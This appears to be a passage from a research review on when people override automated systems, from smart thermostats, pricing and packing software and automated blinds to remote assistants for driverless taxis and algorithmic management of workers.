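| | Brandon and colleagues | Bailey and colleagues, utility control | Blonz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| If residents did nothing | The thermostat followed the schedule they had programmed | The utility cut their use for three hours | The software let the house warm up by a few degrees at most |
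| Reason to save at a particular hour | None in most households' prices | A payment | A higher price |
| Main outcome | All electricity and gas | Electricity during events | Running time of the air conditioner |
| Result | No clear change | 26.3% less | 88% less in the expensive hours |
| Overrides | About 1.7 a day | About 4% of devices in events | On about 5% of days |

Prices explain part of the difference. More than 90% of the Californian households paid a price that depended on their total use, regardless of the hour. An override at six in the evening, when the grid was under strain, cost them no more than one at midnight. The thermostat did better when households had a reason to save at a particular time. On 18 days when the local utility, PG&E, asked customers to conserve, homes with the thermostat used 4% less electricity than they would have without it. But 18 days is a small sample,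 and alerts from the state's grid operator had no detectable effect.

The choice of outcome measure also affects which systems look successful. A device that moves electricity use from six o'clock to nine looks like a success if researchers measure peak use, but a failure if they measure total use. If Brandon and colleagues had applied their own measure to the Canadian programme, three or four events a month followed by a rebound would barely have shown up.

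The override rates in the table look further apart than they are, because no one has counted overrides the same way in California and Ontario. The Californian figure includes every manual change, at any hour and in either direction. The Ontario figure includes only days on which someone turned the temperature down between 11 a.m. and 5 p.m., and leaves out days when a manual setting was already in force at 10 a.m.

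Even so, a real difference probably remains, and the default effect can't explain it alone, because the Californian schedules also ran by default and residents still overrode them. One explanation is that people keep defaults they can easily live with. The Canadian utility acted for a few hours a month, largely on equipment that nobody notices is off. The Ontario software made small changes, many of them in empty houses. In California the schedule determined how warm the house was every hour of every day, so residents had many more occasions to disagree with it.

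Who set the goal also matters. The engineers who predicted savings assumed that residents wanted to use less energy, but the residents had written their own schedules and changed their minds when they felt cold. In the other two experiments, the goal set by the utility or built into the software was to use less energy at certain hours, and households had agreed to this within limits. Someone who has accepted payment for a cooler living room on a particular evening has less reason to override the setting than someone who only guessed a month earlier how warm they would want it.

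### Merchants, packers and price managers

Companies let employees override software partly because it sometimes makes absurd mistakes when no one supervises it. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca describe a textbook whose price an automatic system raised to $23 million, and thousands of products that went on sale for £0.01, which cost many small sellers up to £100,000. Anyone who looked at those prices could have corrected them, but most overrides are harder to judge.

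Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, studied a retailer of replacement car parts. Its software picked products to remove from particular stores, but merchants, the employees who decide what the stores stock, could overrule it. For each of some 4,400 products, the company followed the software in a randomly chosen 15% or so of the affected stores and the merchant in the rest. Overall, the merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. They reduced it for mature and declining products but raised it for products whose sales were still growing.

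A likely reason is that software learns from past sales. A part for a recent car model sells slowly until those cars start to wear out, and an experienced merchant knows that they will. For an older part, the sales record already contains most of what the merchant could add, and the rest of the merchant's judgment may be little more than attachment to a familiar product.

In most versions of the analysis, the merchant's advantage on a growing product was roughly three times the software's advantage on an older one. Merchants must therefore have lost money overall because far more of the disputed products were old than growing. The retailer would do better by letting merchants decide about growing products and the software about the rest than by abolishing the override. The size of the benefit is uncertain because a few extreme cases account for much of both effects, but the pattern remains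 when the researchers reduce the influence of those cases.

In the warehouses of the Chinese company Alibaba, software tells packers which box to use and the order in which to pack the items. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that packers deviated from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, and that the deviations made packing slower. They attribute the deviations to two causes. In an "information deviation", the packer knows something that the software doesn't and has a better solution. Someone holding a padded jacket, for example, can feel that it will squash into a smaller box. In a "complexity deviation", the packer can't or doesn't want to follow the instructions exactly, perhaps because eight items fit only if each one is turned a particular way.

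Sun and colleagues changed the packing software so that it predicted which packages a worker was likely to move to a larger box and adjusted its instructions for those packages beforehand. Alibaba then randomly assigned orders to the old or new software. Among the targeted packages, workers switched to a larger box 23.8% of the time with the new software, compared with 29.5% with the old, and average packing time was 4.5% lower. The effect across the whole warehouse must have been smaller, because the software left most packages alone. Workers still rejected the recommended box for nearly a quarter of the targeted packages, so they were responding to a good deal that the new software hadn't learned.

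Companies also automate pricing but let people change the results. In *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments with about 700,000 products at the online fashion retailer Zalando, where managers can change prices set by an algorithm. Some kinds of intervention harmed the company's results and others improved them. The researchers could also predict the quality of an intervention from data, so a company could allow the promising ones and block the rest.

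### Informed and uninformed overrides

These results suggest a distinction between informed overrides, in which a person acts on something relevant that the machine doesn't know, and uninformed ones, in which the person has no such knowledge. An average over both kinds can be misleading. Suppose that a shop's staff override its software 1,000 times. In 200 cases they know something useful and earn the shop an extra 40 dollars each time. In the other 800 they lose it 15 dollars each time. Overrides cost the shop a net 4,000 dollars, and a manager who saw only that figure would ban them.

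Now suppose the shop has a filter that classifies each override correctly 80% of the time. It lets through 160 of the useful overrides, worth 6,400 dollars, and 160 of the harmful ones, which cost 2,400 dollars. The shop ends up 4,000 dollars better off than with a ban, even though four out of five attempted overrides were harmful.

The filter can go out of date, however. If the shop blocks every override that the filter flags, it never learns which of them would have worked. The same problem arises in Saketos and colleagues' model of a machine that consults experts. The shop could check the filter by letting through a few of the flagged overrides at random. Staff might also stop looking for errors if most of their corrections were blocked.

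Asking people for a reason is a simpler way to separate the two kinds. A merchant who writes "these cars come out of warranty next year" gives the company a claim to check and perhaps add to the software. This takes time on every override, and people can invent reasons, but Alibaba's case shows that a company can learn from overrides that its software would otherwise treat as noise.

Residents nearly always have information that their thermostat lacks, namely whether they are comfortable. By the definition above, most household overrides are therefore informed, even when they waste energy.

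### Whether an override is a mistake

Profit is a reasonable test of a stocking decision, because the merchant's job is to make money for the retailer. Energy use is a much poorer test of a heating decision, because residents both pay for the gas and feel the warmth, and may sensibly choose to buy more. The Californian households used about as much energy as they would have with their old thermostats, but they still benefited if the new ones kept their homes warm when they wanted.

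Brandon and colleagues acknowledge that a desire for comfort explains much of what people did, and they ask whether people value these devices for reasons other than saving energy. They can't answer this because they have no data on satisfaction or on temperature settings in the control homes. Their result matters more to the energy providers that subsidise the thermostats, since a household can be content with a thermostat that was a poor use of the provider's money. In 2019, 170 American providers subsidised them, largely because of predicted savings.

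It is equally risky to assume that people who don't override are satisfied. Blonz and colleagues argue that overriding a thermostat takes little effort and that people do it when a room becomes too warm. They infer that the others accept a small loss of comfort in exchange for the saving, at roughly C$0.37 to C$0.57 per degree. But the Canadian households in the app programme passed up payments of several dollars to avoid a few taps on a phone, so a similarly small effort could also keep people from overriding a thermostat when they are uncomfortable.

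The Canadian experiment is the best evidence on this point because it tested the same equipment with opposite defaults. Most households left their devices off when the utility had switched them off, and on when it hadn't. The two groups were similar, so it is unlikely that both were expressing a firm preference. Most people probably didn't care much whether a water heater was on or off for three hours. If so, the utility can fairly choose the default that helps the grid, provided that the minority who do care can easily opt out. This argument weakens as the change becomes harder to live with, and it fails if the utility removes the opt-out in an emergency, as Xcel did for its customers in Colorado.

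Some of the inaction did reflect what people wanted. At the end of the Canadian trial, Bailey and colleagues asked participants how often taking part had been worth their time. Those who answered "always" had cut their use by about 15 percentage points more than those who answered "never", after allowing for their programme and appliances. Households with incomes above C$150,000 had cut about 10 points less than those below C$50,000. Because people answered after the trial, some may have judged whether it was worth their time by how much they had earned, but it is at least reasonable that richer households give less attention to earning a few dollars.

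The people in these experiments were also more willing than most. The Canadian utility emailed about 306,000 households and advertised in other ways, and roughly 9,000 joined the app from which the researchers drew their sample, excluding tenants and anyone in a flat. The Ontario customers had already bought a smart thermostat and agreed to share its data. They didn't know that Ecobee's message was part of an experiment, so their behaviour was more natural, but they also hadn't agreed to take part in one. A utility that enrolled everybody by default would reach many people who would have refused these invitations, and it should expect more than 4% to opt out.

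Companies supplied the equipment, data or workplace for all of this research, but the results aren't always flattering. Opower, which designed the Californian thermostat's app, provided data for a paper that found no clear savings, and it could review the text only for factual accuracy. Companies also shape the research less visibly, by choosing what they record. A warehouse already logs packing time, so researchers use that as the outcome, even if the packers would have chosen a different measure.

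If Bainbridge's argument about lost practice applies here, people would get worse at running their own homes once a utility does it for them, but none of the trials lasted long enough to show whether this happens. Households' responses in Canada stayed fairly consistent over the 17 months, and the main results from Ontario cover eight weeks.

The logs also record changes by household, so Brandon and colleagues couldn't see who in a home had the app or who had made a change. If one resident turns the heating up and another turns it down an hour later, the log contains two overrides, and each may have been right for the person who made it.

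## Studies of daily life in automated homes and offices

Researchers can learn who changed a setting, and why, by interviewing people, reading their diaries and returning a year later. These methods cover far fewer homes than logs of overrides do.

### What a learning thermostat got wrong

For *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, Yang and Newman (2013) interviewed 23 people in 19 American households that had bought the first version of the Nest thermostat. In ten of the households, someone also kept a diary for three weeks. The thermostat learned a schedule and switched to an energy-saving "away" mode when its motion sensor had detected nobody for about two hours.

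Most participants preferred the learning thermostat to their old one, largely because of its display and phone app. Nine said it remembered their settings well enough, and many of these nine kept regular hours or constant temperatures. Eight said the learning worked badly.

The thermostat's typical error was to treat a one-off change as a habit. One man's pregnant daughter came to stay and disliked the heat, so the family turned the temperature down, and the software added the change to the daily schedule. The man had been pleased with the thermostat in February, but by August he was thinking of removing it.

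Because of errors by the motion sensor, the thermostat sometimes went into away mode when someone was home and sometimes stayed out of it when everyone had left. A man working at home found that his room had warmed to about 80°F because the thermostat had gone into away mode. He turned the feature off, but still walked past the thermostat once an hour for the next six hours to make sure that it detected him. A week later he found that the air conditioning had run all day while he was out. He regretted turning the feature off but didn't turn it back on, because he expected the thermostat to go into away mode again while he was home. In four of the ten diary households, the thermostat wasted energy at some point by staying out of away mode when everyone had left.

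Some people corrected the thermostat's schedule by deleting odd entries, and others changed their own behaviour to give the software better data. One man erased a schedule that was "all over the map" and from then on adjusted the temperature no more than three times a day. After he later deleted some temporary changes that the software had stored, it stopped learning. He never found out why and assumed it was his fault. Another man suspected he had told the thermostat "I'm home" too often and taught it never to use away mode. Months later he blamed its position on the wall instead. Neither man had a way to test his theory. Even so, only one of the 19 households had abandoned the device, and most people who disliked the learning feature left it on as long as it made no drastic changes.

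Yang and Newman suggest letting people mark a change as exceptional so that the software ignores it, but they note that people may not know at the time whether it is. Google later said that the software waits for similar adjustments on a couple of days in a row before adapting, which should filter out a single hot evening but not a daughter's visit. Marking changes also takes effort. In *Human-in-the-loop machine learning*, Gómez-Carmona, Casado-Mansilla and colleagues (2024) cite an experiment in which most participants eventually stopped supplying data to a learning system because it took time, the results were inaccurate and they saw little reward.

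### After a year

For *Making Sustainability Sustainable* (2014), Yang, Newman and Forlizzi returned to nine of the households 12 to 21 months after installation. Many of the 15 people they interviewed couldn't remember when they had last looked at the schedule. The researchers asked them to look at it again, along with the record of when the heating and cooling had run. In four of the nine homes, the thermostat was not doing what the residents believed.

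The man who had once walked past his thermostat every hour now said that he didn't need to "babysit" it. On workdays it let his empty house warm to 85°F. But he had never changed the away mode setting of 80°F, so when he left for a weekend he paid for more cooling than on a workday. Another couple had two thermostats and discovered that one of them had no schedule, although its learning feature was on. A third participant hadn't checked his for about a year and said he trusted it partly because it lit up when he put his hand near it. These people no longer noticed their thermostats, which is what Weiser wanted for computers, but they also didn't notice the thermostats' mistakes and might never have found them without the interviews.

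People neglect ordinary thermostats too. Yang and colleagues also followed 16 people who had them, several of whom set a schedule once a season and left it. One woman forgot to turn the heating back up from 64°F to 70°F, and realised only after her husband had remarked on the cold two days in a row. But owners of manual thermostats know that the devices won't adjust themselves, whereas several Nest owners assumed that the software was making the adjustments for them.

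Nineteen households are enough to prove that a kind of failure happens and to show how it unfolds, but not to estimate how common it is. The households were also unusual. The Nest cost $249 when a programmable thermostat cost $30 to $40, and many of the main users were software developers or designers. If they couldn't work out how the software learned, other people would probably struggle too. Early adopters are a poor guide on other points. Some adjusted the temperature constantly in the first week because it was fun, which gave the software much messier data than an indifferent owner would have.

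Other studies have larger samples but less detail about each home. Méndez, Meier and colleagues examined records from 1,263 Ecobee thermostats in California between 2017 and 2025 for *Who Programs Their Thermostat and How?* (2026). Households in the largest group (63.4% of the thermostats) used only the three default schedules, "Home", "Sleep" and "Away", and the temperatures in the three barely differed. The group's settings didn't shift over the nine years, even in 2020, when the pandemic kept many people at home. Another 29.5% added their own schedules. Names in the records include "yoga", "puppy" and "beforesolar".

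Méndez and colleagues conclude that nearly two-thirds of the thermostats run essentially as shipped, so whoever chooses the factory settings largely determines how these homes use energy. This conclusion about defaults is reasonable, but the evidence that people never revisit their settings is weaker, because a group's average can stay flat while individual households change in opposite directions. The analysis also covers schedules but not overrides, so it would miss someone who never edits the schedule but turns the dial every evening. Keeping the factory names doesn't prove indifference either, since forty households kept them but chose winter settings of about 65°F when at home, 60°F when asleep and 58°F when out.

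The researchers estimate that a change to the factory schedule could reach about 2.2 million Californian households. This estimate assumes that their sample represents all smart thermostat owners in the state, but the people who donated their data tend to have higher incomes and newer, larger homes. Donors may also take more interest in their thermostats than other owners do, in which case the share of passive users among those other owners would be even higher.

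### Blinds and lights at work

Office workers notice at once when a blind comes down in front of them, while a wrong temperature can go unnoticed for months. Reinhart and Voss (2003), in *Monitoring manual control of electric lighting and blinds*, followed ten German offices from March to December 2000, where the external blinds moved automatically and occupants could override them. People accepted automatic opening more readily than closing. Luna-Navarro, Lori and colleagues (2023), in *Semi-automated vs manually controlled dynamic facades*, mention override rates as high as 88% in earlier research. That figure comes from the German offices and covers only the times when the blinds had come down to keep out the sun.

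*Building automation and perceived control* (Meerbeek, te Kulve and colleagues, 2014) reports 3,433 blind movements in 40 offices in the Netherlands over five months. Users started 73.6% of them. *Impact of blinds usage on energy consumption*, which draws on the same offices, reports that most occupants switched the automatic mode off permanently. Every later movement in those offices was the user's, so the 73.6% doesn't measure how often users reversed automatic movements. On average, the software moved the blinds in each office only about once every four or five days.

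Automation can also weaken a habit even when no one overrides the system. In 1995, researchers monitored 63 private offices for 11 months. Some had sensors that turned off the lights in empty rooms. People with working sensors were less likely to switch off the lights themselves when they left, so any delay before the sensor acted wasted electricity they might otherwise have saved.

*Optimizing Automated Shading Systems in Office Buildings by Exploring Occupant Behaviour* (Derbas, 2024) gives two common explanations for why people reject automatic blinds. Either they want control, or they want particular conditions that the software doesn't provide. The difference matters to designers because better predictions would satisfy only the second wish.

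Luna-Navarro and colleagues compared purely manual blinds with automatic ones that people could override. Eleven people in an Italian office had the automatic system for 17 days, manual control for 17 days and then the automatic system again. When the sun was in view and strong enough, the software tilted the slats to block it. If someone overrode the software, it was suspended for half an hour.

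Participants were more satisfied with their personal control when the blinds were automatic, although they could adjust them in both conditions. They probably judged control partly by its results. Their satisfaction with control rose and fell with their satisfaction with temperature and daylight. With manual blinds, people didn't make adjustments until the glare bothered them, and by then the room was heating up. At the desks nearest the window, the temperature exceeded 27°C for 73 hours in the manual period, compared with 12 and 19 hours in the two automatic periods.

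The same people complained more often about lack of daylight and view when the blinds were automatic, and they split evenly on whether the system was disruptive. Like the Germans, they liked the system better when it opened the blinds. The comparison is fragile because it included only 11 people, working in rotation due to the pandemic as autumn turned to winter. Two of the researchers also worked for a company that builds façades. Still, the study shows that automation need not reduce people's sense of control if they can override it.

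Some offices have had little trouble with automated blinds and shades. *Office Worker Response to an Automated Venetian Blind and Electric Lighting System* (1998) describes a pilot in which most of the 14 office workers were satisfied and few complained. Derbas found few overrides in a Luxembourg office building with both internal and external shades, which give people a second way to deal with glare. *Automated blinds with light feedback to increase occupant satisfaction and energy saving* (2016) describes two experiments with a virtual window, in which an interface that signalled the blinds' current and upcoming actions raised satisfaction and reduced the number of corrections.

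### Writing the rules oneself

Residents who don't want software to guess their habits can write rules for it. The main method is trigger-action programming, in which a person pairs a trigger with an action, such as "if the front door opens after sunset, turn on the hall light". The online service IFTTT, short for "if this, then that", made the format popular. Blase Ur and colleagues found in *Practical Trigger-Action Programming in the Smart Home* (2014) that such rules could express most of the behaviours people wanted from a smart home. In a test with 226 participants, inexperienced users quickly learned to write rules with several triggers or actions.

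A rule that works alone can fail in combination with another. Suppose that a resident with a motorised skylight writes two rules:

- If the room gets warmer than 26°C, open the skylight.
- If it starts to rain, close the skylight.

In this example, one rule opens a skylight when the room passes 26°C, and a second closes it when rain starts. Each rule runs once, at the moment its trigger occurs. On Monday the room passes 26°C at 2:00 and the skylight opens. The skylight closes when rain starts at 2:20. The rain stops at 2:40, but the room has stayed above 26°C, so the first rule doesn't run again and the room keeps heating up. On Tuesday the rain starts at 2:00, when the skylight is already closed. The room passes 26°C at 2:20 and the skylight opens in the rain. The second rule has already run, so the skylight stays open until someone notices and closes it.

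Adding "and it isn't raining" to the first rule solves Tuesday's problem. Monday's requires a third rule that opens the skylight if the rain stops and the room is above 26°C. Neither original rule mentions the rain stopping, so the resident has to think of it. A different system might apply each rule for as long as its condition holds. On a hot, wet afternoon, the rules would then conflict, and the resident would have to say which takes priority. In *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming*, Justin Huang and Maya Cakmak (2015) found that people interpret this distinction between momentary events and lasting conditions inconsistently.

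Missing triggers seem to be common. In *Automatic Trigger Generation for Rule-based Smart Homes*, Chandrakana Nandi and Michael Ernst (2016) analysed 96 user-written rules for openHAB, an open-source home automation platform, and found that 80% had too few triggers to behave correctly. Some of these gaps may rarely matter in practice, and openHAB's users tend to be hobbyists who write more complicated rules than most people would.

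Reading a rule isn't a reliable way to find its faults. In *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming*, Will Brackenbury and colleagues (2019) showed 153 people rules, half of them faulty, and asked what would happen. For most of the ten kinds of fault, people had more trouble predicting the behaviour of the faulty rules than that of the correct ones.

Whether a rule is harmful also depends on the home. Milijana Surbatovich and colleagues (2017) judged about half of 19,323 IFTTT rules potentially unsafe because they could leak private information or let an outsider trigger an action. Camille Cobb and colleagues (2020) examined 732 rules that 28 people had installed and found that a much smaller share posed a realistic risk to those people. Many of the rules also monitored somebody else, such as a relative or neighbour, who might not know about it.

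Language models can write automation rules so that residents don't have to. In *Sasha*, Evan King and colleagues (2024) built an assistant that responds to loose requests such as "make it cozy" by adjusting devices or creating routines. People who tried it saw it devise creative plans, but also saw its limits when they made up their own requests. A hands-on trial like this can't show what people do after a year, by which time the Nest owners had stopped checking. Today's models are much more capable and would probably write the third skylight rule unprompted. But a resident who never wrote the rules may find it harder to work out which one opened the skylight.

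### Whose home it is

In 18 of Yang and Newman's 19 households, the person mainly in charge of the thermostat was a man. Other residents often used it like their old thermostat, without learning its advanced features. One father thought his family set the temperature too high or too low, so he set the schedule by hand to keep the software from learning from their changes. They could still override the thermostat.

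In *Who's In Control?*, Christine Geeng and Franziska Roesner (2019) found the same pattern with other devices in a study of 18 people in shared smart homes. Whoever installed the devices had an outsized role in choosing, controlling and repairing them. The other residents voiced few privacy concerns, but most participants had brought the devices home themselves, so the study may have missed such complaints.

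Unequal skill doesn't always leave the less expert person worse off. One woman in Yang and Newman's study had found her old thermostat so confusing that she wore a sweatshirt indoors in summer rather than adjust the air conditioning. Her husband was the main user of their Nest thermostat, but the phone app let her change the temperature herself. Some tenants may have less control than she did. Méndez and colleagues found five thermostats close together with nearly identical settings, all active from 2022, and inferred that a property manager probably ran them.

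Abusive partners can use control of a home's devices to intimidate. For *Thermostats, Locks and Lights* (2018), Nellie Bowles of the *New York Times* interviewed more than 30 people, including victims, lawyers and shelter workers. One woman's air conditioner switched off without her touching it. The code for another woman's front door changed every day. Because the devices work over the internet, a partner can continue this intimidation after moving out.

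Abuse through connected technology takes little technical skill. Diana Freed and colleagues (2018), in *"A Stalker's Paradise"*, drew on accounts from 89 survivors of abuse and professionals who help them, and found that abusers mostly used ordinary features of phones and online accounts, often because they owned the account or knew the password. Such studies show that security designed to keep strangers out offers little protection against someone with a valid login. They can't show what share of connected homes is affected, because they recruit people who have already sought help and those who support them.

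A button on the device to cut off all remote control would let anyone in the house override the account holder. But the account holder would see that the device had gone offline, and Bowles reports a lawyer's warning that disconnecting devices can provoke further violence. A safer design might let a resident leave quietly with a separate account and a record of who changed what, though an abuser could use that record to track the resident's movements.

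## Studies of the people who work behind automated systems

Companies that run automated services also employ people to help the software, check its output and maintain the machines. Customers rarely meet these workers. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey sent seven companies 14 questions about the people who remotely assist driverless vehicles. All seven, including the driverless truck company Aurora (2026), replied with letters that describe the work in unusual detail, though each company chose what to include.

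### How a driverless taxi gets help

Nobody at Waymo continuously watches its taxis drive. According to Waymo's letter, the driving software requests help when it meets an ambiguous situation, such as an obstacle with no obvious way round it, sometimes even when it could confidently go on alone. The system matches the request with a free worker certified for that type of task, who looks at the scene and answers a question or suggests a path. Meanwhile the software keeps control of the car, and it usually resolves the problem before the worker replies. It can use or reject any reply. The exchange typically lasts seconds, and the worker then returns to a pool to wait for a request from any other car. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, compared this to phoning a friend, according to Colorado Politics' *What happens when robotaxis meet motorcades in DC?* (2026).

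Workers see different information at different companies. At Zoox, they see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, and they also see the software's next planned action. At Motional, the software sends a proposed plan, and the worker can approve it or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get round a blocked pick-up area. Motional's workers have no access to cameras or microphones inside the car. Waymo's workers sometimes check whether a car is occupied or dirty, so at least some of them presumably see the interior.

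These workers also differ in how much depends on them. A Waymo car often keeps driving without an answer from a worker. A Motional car typically comes to a safe stop before it requests help, and if nobody can solve the problem remotely, it stays stopped and the company may send someone to it. A worker who approves a stopped car's plan is close to what Baum and Laux call a gate, even though the software makes the final check before the car moves.

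All seven companies wrote that people do not drive their vehicles remotely in normal operation. As a last resort, Tesla's workers can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 mph, for instance to move it out of a dangerous place before a recovery team could arrive. Waymo has a tool that moves a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but it told Markey that nobody had used it outside training.

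A delay matters more when remote workers drive a car than when they only advise it. Waymo's signals take about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and its American centres, and 250 milliseconds for its centres in the Philippines. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' replies, treats the 100-millisecond difference as a safety risk and cites research in which a delay of 300 milliseconds could make remote driving dangerous. But Waymo's workers give advice, and they need seconds to read a scene and respond, so an extra tenth of a second makes little difference. It would matter more to someone steering a Tesla remotely, but Tesla gave no figure for its delays.

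### A wrong answer about a school bus

The companies also told Markey that their software would reject unsafe guidance, but that safeguard can fail. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which gives preliminary findings from the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes an example from Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026. An empty Waymo stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The software sent a worker in Novi, Michigan, a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it, and there was no crash.

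The software's ability to reject a worker's advice protects better against bad routes than against wrong answers to its requests for information. In Waymo's own example of this safeguard, a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. The sensors could detect the cyclist regardless of the worker's advice. In Austin, the software had requested help with the fact that the worker got wrong, so it probably had little basis for rejecting the answer.

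Markey's staff asked whether the worker had lacked a US driving licence. That seems unlikely, because Waymo accepts foreign licences for its staff in the Philippines and this worker was in Michigan. A poor image or a hurried look could also be the cause, which the NTSB has not yet determined. A month earlier, Waymo had announced a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles after other cars had passed school buses. This car stopped, but started moving again because of the worker's answer.

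Some remote workers do more than answer prompts. The NTSB reports that after a Waymo hit a student pedestrian in Santa Monica, a worker in Novi called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb. A senior Waymo team in the United States handles collisions, talks to police and passengers, arranges towing and collects data for regulators.

### How many cars each worker serves

Waymo withheld its official ratio of workers to vehicles as confidential, but disclosed that about 70 remote assistants are on duty at any time, roughly half of them in the Philippines. Waymo (2026) published the same total alongside a fleet size of 3,000 vehicles, which comes to about 43 vehicles per worker on duty. However, the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026) points out that it is unclear how many of the vehicles are on the road at once.

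Waymo's figures put a limit on how much help its cars can receive. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. The cars complete about 400,000 paid trips in that time, so remote assistants can spend at most 106 seconds on the average trip. That is too little for a person to guide every car throughout its journey. But if a typical exchange took ten seconds, assistants would have time for ten per trip, so the figures are consistent with help on nearly every trip or on very few.

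All seven companies refused to disclose the number of requests, which would settle the question. Waymo argued that a raw count would be a poor measure of how well its software drives, because the software resolves most requests before a worker answers. Waymo could address this by publishing the number of requests that workers answered.

Motional instead gave a trend without the total number of interactions. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles, and by 2026 only about 6% did. Motional attributes the change to better software, which is plausible, but the percentages aren't enough to tell whether its workers are less busy. The total would have fallen by almost nine-tenths if the number of other requests stayed the same, but it could also have stayed level while other requests increased more than ninefold.

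Averages also don't show how bad the worst days are. During a blackout in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, according to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation. Emergency dispatchers phoned the company 31 times, and one call spent 53 minutes on hold. Staffing models identify this kind of surge from a shared cause as a risk. The committee notes in its *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) that Waymo has since updated its software to cope better with dark traffic signals. The robotics researcher Missy Cummings expects motorcades, protests and road closures to cause similar trouble in Washington, D.C.

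One version of a Californian bill, SB 1246, would have required at least one remote worker for every five taxis. With 3,000 taxis on the road, that would mean at least 600 people on duty. The committee cited research by Bogg and Birrell, who found that people supervising automated vehicles did best with five. They could cope with up to nine for a short time, while those with only three tended to mistake normal driving for a fault. But Bogg and Birrell studied people who watch vehicles continuously. The best number could be much higher for Waymo's workers, who answer separate requests.

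The governor signed a version of the bill in September 2026. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) summarizes it without mentioning a staffing ratio. The bill's digest, on a site run by CalMatters, instead describes a duty to maintain enough "communications capacity" for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions. A company could have the capacity to connect every car but too few people to answer.

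### Shifts, pay and depots

The letters are more informative about working conditions than about workload.

| Company | Most direct control a worker has | Typical shift | How the company judges the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Advice only | 12 hours, day or night | Unspecified measures of efficiency and performance |
| May Mobility | Suggests or approves driving choices | About 7 hours of work, plus 80 minutes of breaks | Records of interactions, and managers' observation |
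| Motional | Approves a plan or suggests another | Not stated | Requests completed, and time taken to connect and resolve them |
| Tesla | Driving at up to 10 mph, as a last resort | 7.5 hours of active work | Random audits of cases |
| Waymo | Advice, plus an emergency tool that moves a car at 2 mph | About 9 hours | Correctness and handling time |

Waymo and Motional both measure speed, which could conflict with careful checking, since checking takes time, as it did in Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment. A Waymo worker who makes a mistake loses their certificate immediately and has to retrain before returning to live work, so working too quickly also carries a penalty. Waymo lets tired workers log out and reassigns their tasks automatically. The letters contain no accounts from workers, so it is unclear whether they feel free to log out.

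None of the letters includes wages. Aurora's remote assistants are employees who can receive bonuses and shares, while Waymo manages its staff in the Philippines through outside vendors. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the staff in the Philippines came up when Markey questioned Peña at a Senate hearing.

In *Cleaning Up Poop*, Reist (2026) interviewed a Waymo depot worker for the Bay Area Current, an interview that Jalopnik summarised in *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare*. The worker earned $29 an hour from a contractor, Transdev, and had a week of training. The job was to park and charge the cars, collect their data and fix technical problems. Dirty cars went to a cleaner, who on weekend nights often dealt with vomit and faeces. Handlers learned which depot they would work at only two hours before a shift.

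That is one person's experience, but the work is extensive. Each depot has about 70 workers, according to Jalopnik, which is as many as the remote assistants Waymo has on duty worldwide. A taxi driver would have done some of this cleaning and charging between fares. FOX 5 DC's *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028* reports that a bill in Washington, D.C., would give workers at such maintenance sites the right to organise.

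### Checking purchases from another country

Amazon's checkout-free shops led to a similar dispute over how much work people did out of sight. The shops use cameras and shelf sensors to track what customers pick up, and Amazon charges them after they leave. In April 2024 the news site The Information reported that people had reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022, and that more than 1,000 people in India worked on the system.

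Amazon called this account inaccurate. It said the staff mainly labelled video to improve the software and checked only the small minority of visits in which the software could not determine the purchases with confidence. It also denied that anyone watched shoppers live.

Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as a review. Labeling a recording after the customer has paid helps to train the software but doesn't affect that customer's bill, while settling an uncertain purchase does. Both tasks could involve watching the same video, so a single count of "reviews" could be accurate but misleading. Separate figures would have been the most direct answer to the report, but Amazon didn't publish them.

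Labelling also changes the work left for people. Motional's remote workers review path plans, which the company then uses as training data to reduce the need for their help. If this succeeds, the easy requests will disappear first, leaving the workers with the harder ones, as Bainbridge predicted for operators of automated plants.

### Control rooms

Bainbridge's operators have already been through such a change. In control rooms for power, transport and emergency services, people used to watch hundreds of readings, follow trends and make most of the important decisions themselves. A single room may now cover a network across a whole country and receive thousands of alerts, along with data from many connected systems. No one can read all of that, so software filters the alerts, predicts faults and sometimes makes simple decisions. Operators now spend more time on ambiguous events and on coordinating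 with others, such as a fire service that needs an energy company to cut the power.

Operators depend on the software that filters their alerts. If it hides a relevant alert, they may never learn that there was a decision to make. If it hides too little, they have too much to read just when many things are going wrong. Operators need to know how the software chooses what they see, particularly since an organisation may hold them responsible for an incident the software helped to cause.

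Remote assistants have an even narrower view. A control-room operator usually follows one network for a whole shift and can come to understand it, while a Waymo assistant sees a few seconds of one car's journey before getting a request from another car, which may be in a different city. These short exchanges spare assistants the tedium of watching a screen where nothing happens, but leave them with little context beyond what the software presents. There is little research on how years of reduced manual control affect operators' thinking, and none on remote assistants because the job is too new.

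### Workers whom software directs

Many more people are managed by software than work behind it. "Algorithmic management" means using software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025), an OECD study, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. It found that 90% of the American firms used at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% of firms in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% of firms in Japan.

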